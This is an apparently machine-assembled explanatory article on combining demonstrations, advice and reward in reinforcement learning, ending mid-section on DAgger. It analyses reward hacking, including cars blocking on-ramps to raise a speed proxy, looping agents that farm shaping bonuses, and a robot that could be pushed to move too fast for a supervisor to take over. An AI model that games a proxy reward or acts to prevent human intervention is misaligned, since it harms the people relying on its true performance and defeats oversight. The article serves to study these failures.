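# Imitation and reward maximisation in reinforcement learning: combining demonstrations, advice and reward

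## Two objectives: copying a demonstrator and maximising reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot controller, a game-playing program, a chatbot) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Imitation learning trains the agent to act like a demonstrator, a person or system that already performs the task. The agent learns from recordings of the demonstrator's behaviour, called demonstrations. The demonstrator can be a human, an older control program or another trained agent.

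Many systems combine the two methods. Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers first trained a network to predict human players' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Chatbot developers similarly train a language model on written examples first and then on reward. In the second stage, they have usually penalised the model for drifting away from a fixed reference copy, although Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, lists several 2026 systems whose developers dropped this penalty.

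The two objectives conflict when the reward favours something the demonstrator would not do. That behaviour may be a better way to do the task, or it may score well while doing harm, and we cannot tell which from the reward alone.

### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mathematical model as it applies to robots. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now.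 Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a policy's expected return, for a given reward function $R$, by

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ assigns to the agent's state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible outcomes of following $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum, so that a policy with a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

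The same quantity has a second form. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. This is the policy's occupancy measure, and the return is the average reward under it:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

"Act as the demonstrator acts" has two natural precise meanings. A policy can give each action the same probability as the demonstrator does in every state, or it can match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which is how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) credits the matching of occupancy measures to work by Ho and Ermon in 2016. The choice makes no difference for an exact copy, since each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, as *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes. It matters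 for an imperfect copy because small differences in action probabilities can add up over many steps, so two policies that are nearly the same in every state can still have very different occupancy measures.

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. A reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and many other things, some of them hard to measure. So designers train agents on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, what they actually care about.

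Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many simulated human drivers. The true reward was minus the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy was average speed. As long as the autonomous cars drove roughly as people do, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes. After training on average speed alone, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely and the average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the human-like policy to about −57,000.

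### The two objectives and what each leaves out

Suppose an engineer has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrated state–action pairs. The simplest imitation objective is to make those actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

This is behaviour cloning. The engineer treats the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer, as in any other supervised learning problem, and adjusts the policy until it predicts the answers well. The reinforcement learning objective, by contrast, is

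$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, R),$$

with the proxy in place of $R$, because the proxy is all the agent has to train on.

The cloning objective scores agreement with the demonstrator and ignores the consequences of actions, so it can penalise a disagreement about which of two empty lanes to use as heavily as one about whether to brake. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe an extreme case in which a car learns to drive near the edge of a cliff. The training method lets the learner drive and asks the expert what to do in each state the learner reaches. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's answer is "straight on" at every remaining step, which is very easy to predict. A learner that is scored only on agreement may therefore do well by driving off the cliff at once. Ross and Bagnell propose giving the learner an estimate,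 even a crude one, of how bad the later consequences of each action will be.

Plain cloning on fixed recordings does not have that incentive, since the learner's own driving never enters the data. A related weakness is that small errors can lead the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where the recordings give no guidance. Another limitation, according to Mu and Su, is that an agent that only imitates cannot outperform its demonstrator. This is true by definition for an exact copy.

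The return objective also ignores how the reward is earned. If blocking an on-ramp earns as much reward as driving well, the objective ranks the two equally, and if blocking the ramp earns more, the objective ranks it higher. Gammelli and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer demonstrations, along with the cost and danger of letting a robot explore freely around people. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from the driving company Waymo, that cars trained on reward alone may be technically safe but drive unnaturally, and may struggle to make progress where other drivers expect human conventions. Those conventions were missing from the reward, but human demonstrations include them without anyone having to specify them.

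### An example with four actions

The trade-off can be stated exactly in a toy case where an agent faces one situation, chooses one of four actions, and stops. The return is the reward of the chosen action, and the occupancy measure is the agent's probability of choosing each action.

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
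| C | 0.0999 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.0001 | 10 | −50 |

A is what the demonstrator usually does. B is better than A but less common, and C is a wasted move. D is the exploit, which scores highest on the proxy but does damage that the proxy does not measure. The demonstrator takes D once in 10,000 decisions, for example by accident.

An imitator that copies these probabilities exactly earns

$$0.60\times 1 + 0.30\times 3 + 0.0999\times 0 + 0.0001\times 10 = 1.501$$

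on the proxy. With −50 in place of the 10, its true return is 1.495, so call it 1.50 on both. (An imitator that always takes the demonstrator's most common action does worse: it picks A every time and earns 1.) A policy that maximises the proxy picks D every time, for 10 on the proxy and −50 in truth. The best policy by the true reward picks B every time and earns 3.

This proxy does well on ordinary checks. Its correlation with the true reward is about 0.85 over the demonstrator's choices. Someone who compared the two rewards on 1,000 recorded decisions would, nine times in ten, see no instance of D and so find no disagreement. The flaw has almost no effect until a training process starts searching for high proxy scores.

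The agent in this example does not need to discover a new action to improve on the demonstrator. The demonstrator already picks B 30% of the time, and the agent can double its true return just by picking B more often. By contrast, a Go program can beat its teachers only by finding some moves they would hardly ever play, and any penalty for departing from the teachers also applies to those moves.

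### Putting the objectives together

The combined objective is the proxy return minus a charge for departing from the demonstrator:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, \tilde R) \;-\; \beta \times \text{departure}(\pi, \text{demonstrator}).$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, and the departure cost is zero for an exact copy. The penalty weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of departure. At $\beta = 0$ the agent only maximises the proxy reward, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes a pure imitator. For the most common departure cost, an exact formula gives the best policy in between. Lu and colleagues instead add a bonus for resemblance to the return, equal to a weight times the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions.

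Builders rarely know the demonstrator's probabilities because they have only a sample of choices. So the penalty often compares the agent with a reference policy, usually an imitator trained beforehand. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (2021) reports a small test in which, on its tasks, pulling the agent towards a cloned policy worked better than pulling it towards the recorded actions.

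The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the two matters a great deal. Take a policy that tosses a fair coin in the four-action example: on heads it acts as the demonstrator would, and on tails it picks D. Its proxy return is 5.75 and its true return is about −24. Then

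$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{demonstrator} \,\|\, \text{policy}) \approx 0.69, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}) \approx 3.91.$$

The 0.69 is an average over what the demonstrator does. The demonstrator almost never picks D, so nearly all of the 0.69 comes from the policy halving the probabilities of A, B and C, which contributes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The 3.91 is an average over what the policy does. The policy picks D half the time, about 5,000 times as often as the demonstrator, and $\ln 5000$ is about 8.5. With $\beta = 2$, the policy's combined score is 4.4 using the lower figure, well above the exact imitator's 1.5, but −2.1 using the higher figure, which is below the imitator's score.

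Behaviour cloning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{demonstrator} \,\|\, \text{policy})$, often called the forward direction, over the demonstrated states. This is equivalent to maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out. The numbers above illustrate this. Given plenty of demonstrations, an exact copy scores an average log-probability of −0.90, which is 0.69 higher than the coin-tossing policy's −1.59.

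The KL penalty in language-model training uses the reverse direction, with the policy first. Lambert describes the forward direction as mass-covering, because the penalty is infinite if the policy rules out anything the demonstrator sometimes does. He describes the reverse direction as mode-seeking, because the penalty counts only actions the policy itself might take, so the policy may drop some of the demonstrator's habits and concentrate on the rewarding ones. For a policy that always picks B, the penalty is infinite in the forward direction and 1.2 nats in the reverse.

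### What "safety" and "performance" mean here

Performance here means the true return. The agent trains on the proxy, so its training score is only indirect evidence of performance. In the four-action example, the highest score coincides with the worst performance.

Safety has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, and it has two parts. One is that the agent should do no worse than the demonstrator:

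$$J(\pi, R) \ge J(\text{demonstrator}, R).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold to define reward hacking. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy, which they call the "base policy". Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. They reason that designers in that position might as well have used the reference policy.

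The other part is that the agent should take no action the demonstrator would never take. Neither part implies the other. A policy that always picks A meets this requirement, but its true return of 1 is below the demonstrator's 1.50. A policy that picks B 99% of the time and D 1% of the time has a higher true return, 2.47, but it picks the harmful action D a hundred times as often as the demonstrator does. Whether the second policy is acceptable depends on whether −50 captures how bad D is. If D causes a road death, most people would want both requirements.

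There is also a mathematical reason to want it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent against the worst true reward compatible with the known correlation. They find that the correlation does not limit how bad that reward can be for states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Both papers' guarantees of improvement therefore cover only policies that keep to states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits.

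In practice, "never" has to mean "less often than some threshold". The demonstrator in the example takes D once in 10,000 decisions, so a faithful imitator would take it about 100 times in a million decisions. Safety in this sense is relative to the demonstrator, so an exact imitator of a reckless driver would also drive recklessly.

### Starting point, extra data or lasting penalty

Engineers put demonstrations to work in several ways, and the differences matter more for safety than the common label "learning from demonstrations" suggests.

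Demonstrations can serve as a starting point. The engineer clones the demonstrator, then discards the recordings and switches to reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's network began this way. The later stage maximises only the return, so in the four-action example the best policy is still D. A good start affects how long the agent takes to find D, and perhaps whether it finds it before training stops, but it does not reliably preserve the demonstrator's good habits. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), a study of scheduling power stations, describes a recurring observation that reinforcement learning can erode the initial policy before the agent's estimates of future reward become reliable.

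Demonstrations can also serve as extra data. Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from samples of it. The engineer adds the demonstrations and their rewards to this buffer, so the agent can learn what the demonstrated actions lead to without first finding them by trial and error. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recorded 200 episodes from a simple rule-based driver. These made up 60% of the training samples at first, falling to none over 1,000 episodes, so that the driver's mediocre policy would not limit the agent for long. In the four-action example, such data would teach the agent early that B gives a reward of 3, but would not discourage it from choosing D.

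A lasting penalty for departing from the demonstrator stays in the objective until training ends, and it is the only one of these uses of demonstrations that changes which policy is best. Where a method stores its demonstrations does not determine whether it uses them as a penalty or as extra data. The dialogue system in *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (2017) uses them as a penalty even though it keeps them in a separate pool, because every update adds an imitation loss on a sample from that pool.

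Many imitation penalties fade during training. Mu and Su describe DAPG, a method whose imitation term shrinks with each round. The rationale is that the demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the agent's own, but would only bias the agent once it has caught up. This reasoning is sound if the reward is right, but if the reward is a flawed proxy, the penalty fades just as the agent becomes good enough to find the flaw.

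In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations in all of these roles to train a simulated robot hand to pick up objects. They began by cloning grasps from existing grasp-planning software, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on lifting the object. In one version, they added 58 human demonstrations for situations where reinforcement learning kept failing. One person recorded them all in a 32-minute virtual-reality session. One training episode in ten replayed a demonstrated situation, and half of those episodes executed the human's grasp. An imitation penalty pulled the policy towards the demonstrated grasps that had worked, with a weight that fell from 1 to 0 over the first 40 of 150 rounds.

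| Policy | Unseen objects, lying flat | Hard cases without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned starting policy | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 83.1% | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 85.2% | 33.6% |

Training on reward greatly improved average performance but lost some grasps that the cloned policy could already perform. This can happen when the objective is an average, because gains on some cases can outweigh losses on others. The demonstrations recovered the loss, including on cases nobody had demonstrated, though most of these involved a demonstrated object in a new pose. The drop from 33.1% to 23.2% probably overstates the loss, since Unni Krishnan and colleagues selected the hard cases because reinforcement learning alone failed on them. Their test of success, whether the object rises at least 5 cm with the fingers in contact, is close to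 what a designer of a grasping robot wants. The experiment had no action like D, so it provides evidence about performance but little about safety under a bad proxy.

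## Collecting demonstrations, corrections and advice

The person who taught the robot hand spent 32 minutes demonstrating grasps. Someone unable to operate the hand could still have told the robot where to grip, or judged its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) calls such signals advice, which a teacher can give without performing the task. The idea dates back to the Advice Taker of 1959, a proposed program described in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960). It would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language, so that people could improve it by telling it things.

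### What to ask of a teacher

Demonstrations give the teacher the most control. Someone who steers a robot with a joystick, or moves its arm by hand, decides both what the robot does and which states it visits. This takes effort, because the teacher has to complete the whole task with full attention. Instructions take less effort, but the robot stays in control and may not follow them. Demonstrations suit fast tasks, where there is no time to speak, while advice suits people who cannot operate the robot. Advice also suits tasks that only an expert can demonstrate but others can judge. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of flying a simulated helicopter.

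Najar and Chetouani divide advice into general and contextual. General advice holds throughout the task, so a teacher can write it down before training starts. Contextual advice depends on the agent's current situation. It is either guidance about the next action or feedback about the last one, and feedback can be evaluative or corrective.

| Form of advice | What it tells the learner | Example |
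|---|---|---|
| General advice | A rule that applies whenever its condition holds | "If a pedestrian is near the kerb, slow down" |
| Guidance | Which action, or which few actions, to try next | "Turn left here" |
| Evaluative feedback | How good the last action was | Pressing a "good" or "bad" key |
| Corrective feedback | What the agent should have done instead | "You should have braked there" |

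A teacher can also watch two recordings of the agent and pick the better one. Najar and Chetouani count this as evaluative feedback, and designers use many such comparisons to infer a reward function.

These signals carry different amounts of information. If four actions are equally likely to be the best, a correct suggestion provides two bits, because it cuts four candidates down to one. A rating provides less on average. If the agent tries one of the four actions and is told it is wrong, three candidates remain, so the rating has provided only about 0.4 bits.

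People may also be better at suggesting actions than at rating them. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students to help an agent with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb out. All the students heard the solution beforehand. Ten rated the car's last action, and the other ten suggested its next one. The students who made suggestions were about twice as accurate as those who gave ratings, and they gave advice on more than twice as many steps.

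Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains much of the gap in accuracy. The students had about half a second per step, so a slow response could be applied to the following step. In Mountain Car the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late suggestion is usually still right, but a late "good" may be applied to a different action from the one the student was judging. I expect suggestions to lose some of this advantage in a task where the best action keeps changing.

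### Four places where advice can enter

A typical agent uses rewards to estimate how good each action is, turns the estimates into a policy, and then picks an action. Najar and Chetouani describe methods that insert advice at each of these points. A teacher's rating of action $a$ in state $s$ can be written as a number $\hat H(s,a)$ that is positive for approval. The designer gives this rating a weight $k$, which often shrinks during training.

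The simplest method is to treat approval as extra reward:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + k\,\hat H(s,a).$$

The agent then plans many steps ahead to earn approval, as it does for any other reward.

Designers can instead add the rating to the value function. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects if it takes $a$ in $s$ and follows its policy afterwards, and the adjusted version is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k\,\hat H(s,a).$$

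The learner now treats the rating as an evaluation of one action rather than as reward to accumulate. Najar and Chetouani warn that this can still disrupt learning, because action values also reflect how close the goal is, which a rating of a single action does not.

Advice can also change the policy directly. For a policy with adjustable parameters $w$, one rule for a rating $f$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

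where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient points in the direction that makes $a$ more probable in $s$, so a rating of +1 makes the action more likely and −1 makes it less likely.

The last option is to override the agent's choice of action at run time and change nothing else. The agent carries out the suggested action and learns only from the reward that follows.

Whether a teacher overrides the agent's actions or changes its reward matters most after the teacher leaves. In the four-action example, if the teacher replaces the agent's choice with B, D is still the best action under the proxy. Adding a permanent penalty of more than 7 for D to the reward would make B the best action.

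The evidence suggests that agents learn faster when ratings act directly on the policy. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed eight ways of combining ratings with reward. Najar and Chetouani report that in Knox and Stone's later experiments, methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the value updates.

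### Learning from ratings alone: TAMER

Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), ignores the environment's reward completely. The agent learns to predict the trainer's ratings and takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating. In its simplest form the prediction is a weighted sum, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action. After a rating $h$, the update is

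$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[h - w\cdot \phi(s,a)\bigr]\,\phi(s,a).$$

If the agent predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8 and the update raises the prediction. When the trainer presses no key, the agent does not update, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

A TAMER agent does not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer considers an action's consequences before rating it. The agent's task is therefore supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning, except that it predicts ratings instead of actions.

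Ratings arrive late, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads each one over several recent steps. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and steps lasted about 0.15 seconds. A rating that arrives at the end of a step then gives that step no credit, the one before it 25%, and the two before that 37.5% each.

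Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by rating their play. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. A reinforcement learning method that Knox and Stone used for comparison cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But methods that searched directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further, so the agents' performance was limited by what the trainers could recognise and teach.

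### Treating labels as evidence: policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat the teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels as noisy evidence about which action is best. Let $c$ be the teacher's consistency, the probability that a label is correct, and let $\Delta_a$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action $a$ in the current state. If exactly one action is best, their rule amounts to

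$$\pi_F(a) \propto \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{\Delta_a}.$$

With $c = 0.8$, each "right" label multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each "wrong" label divides it by 4. At $c = 0.5$ the labels are coin tosses and have no effect. The agent also computes $\pi_R(a)$, the probability that $a$ is best judging by reward alone, and multiplies the two:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_R(a)\,\pi_F(a).$$

Suppose the agent in the four-action example has learned from the proxy to give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.90. A teacher with $c = 0.8$ labels D "wrong" three times and B "right" twice. These labels divide D's weight by 64 and multiply B's by 16. After rescaling, the agent picks B 96% of the time and D about 1% of the time.

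This protection is temporary if the teacher stops giving labels, because $\pi_R$ can become more extreme as the agent collects more proxy reward. If it reaches 0.9999 for D, with the rest divided as before, the same five labels leave D with a probability of 93%. The multiplication rule assumes that the teacher and the reward both provide evidence about the same best action. When the reward is flawed, they support different actions, and the combined policy favours the action with more accumulated evidence.

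Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on tiny versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without advice. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the labels to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the steps and 80% of the labels were correct, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

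Evaluations with simulated teachers cannot measure how frustrating a method is for human teachers. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) criticises earlier evaluations for ignoring frustration, and reports an experiment with people in which a method based on spoken instructions could outperform policy shaping.

### How a bonus becomes a loop

Adding advice to the reward has a particular danger. Imagine a corridor with a start, a middle and a goal. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, a teacher adds 1 every time the agent steps towards the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight there earns $1 + 0.99 \times 11 = 11.89$. Stepping to the middle and back forever earns

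$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \cdots \approx 50.3,$$

so the best policy is never to arrive.

The teacher could subtract 1 for each step backwards, which would cut the value of the loop to about 0.5, but only if the teacher notices those steps. If the teacher praises every forward step and misses half the backward ones, the loop is still worth 25.4, more than twice the value of the direct route. Two-thirds of that teacher's ratings would be positive, close to the 66% average among raters in Bignold and colleagues' trial. The researchers concluded that people comment more readily on actions they think are correct.

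Such loops have occurred in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they gave a bonus for progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in circles and collect it repeatedly. Griffith and colleagues found endless loops in Frogger when they set the bonus above 1. Their Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached.

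Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

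$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, every term except the first potential cancels. The total then depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Any other form of bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment.

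In the corridor, suppose the potential is −2 at the start, −1 in the middle and 0 at the goal. A step from start to middle then gets a bonus of 1.01, and the step back gets a penalty of 0.98. The potential adds exactly 2 to both returns, raising the direct route's from 9.9 to 11.9 and the loop's from 0 to 2, so the loop is no longer attractive.

This guarantee is useful only if the original reward is right. In the four-action example, every action ends the episode, so a potential adds the same amount to all four and D remains the best. An imitation penalty is meant to change the best policy, here by penalising D more than B. Potential-based shaping therefore suits a designer who trusts the reward and wants faster learning, while an imitation penalty is better if the designer suspects the reward is wrong.

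### Takeovers and the limits of a teacher's time

During robot training, a supervisor may watch the learner and take the controls when it is about to fail. The recording that follows is a corrective demonstration. It starts from a state that the learner's own mistakes led to, which ordinary demonstrations tend to miss. (DAgger, a method that asks the expert for the right action in states the learner visits, fills the same gap.)

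The timing of a takeover is also informative, because an engineer can treat the last few actions before it as if the supervisor had rated them "wrong". Treating every uninterrupted action as approved is riskier, because the supervisor may not have been watching.

Takeovers can mislead an agent that also learns from reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, which gives a reward of 8, or a shortcut past a stairwell. On the shortcut, the robot falls and receives −50 unless a supervisor takes over. If the supervisor does, the robot arrives early and receives 10. A robot whose supervisor always takes over will therefore receive 10 every time it tries the shortcut, and will learn to prefer it. Subtracting 5 for each takeover lowers the shortcut's reward to 5 and makes the safe route best. But the penalty also gives the robot an incentive to prevent takeovers, for example by moving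 too fast for the supervisor to react.

Human attention is also limited. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people became bored and frustrated when a learning system kept asking them questions. The policy-shaping rule can be used to estimate how many labels a teacher might need to supply. With $c = 0.8$, an action judged on its own needs three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 98.5% confidence, which takes five labels on average. A larger version of Frogger in Griffith and colleagues' experiments had 33,360 states. Labelling one action five times in each state would take about 46 hours at one label per second.

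A teacher with a limited number of interventions therefore needs a learner that generalises from one state to others, as TAMER does through its description of states and actions. Saving interventions for failures also helps, as in the grasping experiment. Najar and Chetouani describe another approach, in which teaching moves from demonstrations to guidance and then to ratings, with the timing of each switch based on measures such as the agent's performance. Agents can also request help only when they are uncertain.

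### Unreliable teachers and language models

Language models reduce the need for scarce human teaching time. In 2009, Knox and Stone noted that many advice-taking systems required the teacher to write in a programming or scripting language, because computers could not understand ordinary language well enough. A language model can now translate a spoken instruction into a rule. It can also replace the teacher by suggesting an action or giving a rating when the designer describes the situation. This can provide a label at every step, though the labels may be wrong.

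The harm from wrong labels depends on how much weight the agent gives them. Griffith and colleagues tested a method that adds a bonus for approved actions when the agent chooses what to do. In Pac-Man, a large bonus sped up learning when 80% of labels were correct, but when 55% were correct, it made the agent learn much more slowly than it would have without a teacher.

Policy shaping sets the weight through $c$, so the designer needs to estimate $c$ well. If the designer assumes $c = 0.55$ in the earlier example, the five labels lower D only from 90% to 79%. Griffith and colleagues found that assuming this value lost nearly all the benefit of a teacher who was really 80% consistent. Assuming perfect labels sped up learning in their two games, but they warn that overestimating $c$ can produce a poor policy, especially when labels are rare.

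We can estimate $c$ by testing the teacher on states where the best action is known, as Bignold and colleagues did in Mountain Car, or by asking for two labels on the same action and measuring how often they agree. If errors are independent, the agreement rate is $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, so a rate of 68% implies $c = 0.8$, assuming the teacher is right more often than not. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, train a neural network that treats the true quality of each labelled action as a hidden variable, so the agent can generalise from noisy labels to new states.

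Repeated labels are a poor test of a language model because its errors may not be independent. If it misunderstands a situation, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the 100% agreement rate would make it look like a perfect teacher. At $c = 0.8$, the policy-shaping rule would treat those ten answers as evidence of about a million to one, although they are one answer repeated. A person with a firm misconception causes the same problem. Checking a sample of labels against what happened, or against a teacher likely to make different errors, can expose these mistakes.

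Errors in advice last longer when an agent stores the advice and applies it to similar states. Bignold and colleagues describe a method that limits this by gradually reducing the influence of old advice unless the teacher renews it. The method also weakens correct advice, so if the reward is a flawed proxy, an old warning against D would lose influence along with the mistakes.

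## Training an imitator and measuring its errors

Engineers usually turn demonstrations into a policy by behaviour cloning. The policy never acts during training, so cloning needs no reward function, simulator or robot. Once the demonstrations are recorded, the engineer chooses a form for the policy, such as a neural network, and a loss function that measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's.

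Training a policy to predict steering angles with squared error can produce an action that nobody demonstrated. If half the demonstrators swerve left around a tree and half swerve right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is to drive straight at the tree. A policy trained with log loss, which is minus the log-probability of the demonstrated action, can instead give each swerve a probability of about one half, as long as its form allows two separate peaks.

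The engineer checks the result by measuring the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. Holding out whole episodes is best, because neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly identical, and splitting them between training and test data would make the test too easy.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing-game driver trained by behavioural cloning. Its errors on held-out data were close to its errors on the training data, but it still fell off the track three or four times per lap. Adding more demonstration data did not fix this.

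### How one mistake leads to more

A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few images from the edge. When the imitator makes a small steering error, it receives an image unlike most of its training data and is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the middle. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift. Dean Pomerleau, who cloned human steering on a real vehicle in the 1980s, was already adding synthetic examples to counter it, according to Bagnell.

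Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode length. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at step $t$, measured in the states the demonstrator reaches. These probabilities average to the error rate $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.

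Until its first disagreement, the imitator is in the same states as the demonstrator would be. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on, the imitator may be somewhere unfamiliar and lose up to 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ remaining steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

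With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound on the expected loss is 100, the maximum possible for an episode. If errors did not compound, the expected loss would be $T\varepsilon = 1$.

An imitator can reach the bound if it always gets the first of 100 steps wrong and cannot recover, even if it would get the other 99 right in the demonstrator's states. Its error rate on the recordings is 1%, but it loses all 100 steps. If the errors are instead spread evenly, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The expected loss is then about 37 steps if the first error ruins the rest of the episode.

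A lower error rate reduces the loss, but longer episodes quickly offset the reduction. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives a loss of 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

### DAgger

Most mistakes are not irreversible, but the imitator has to learn how to recover from them. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects the examples it needs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this procedure:

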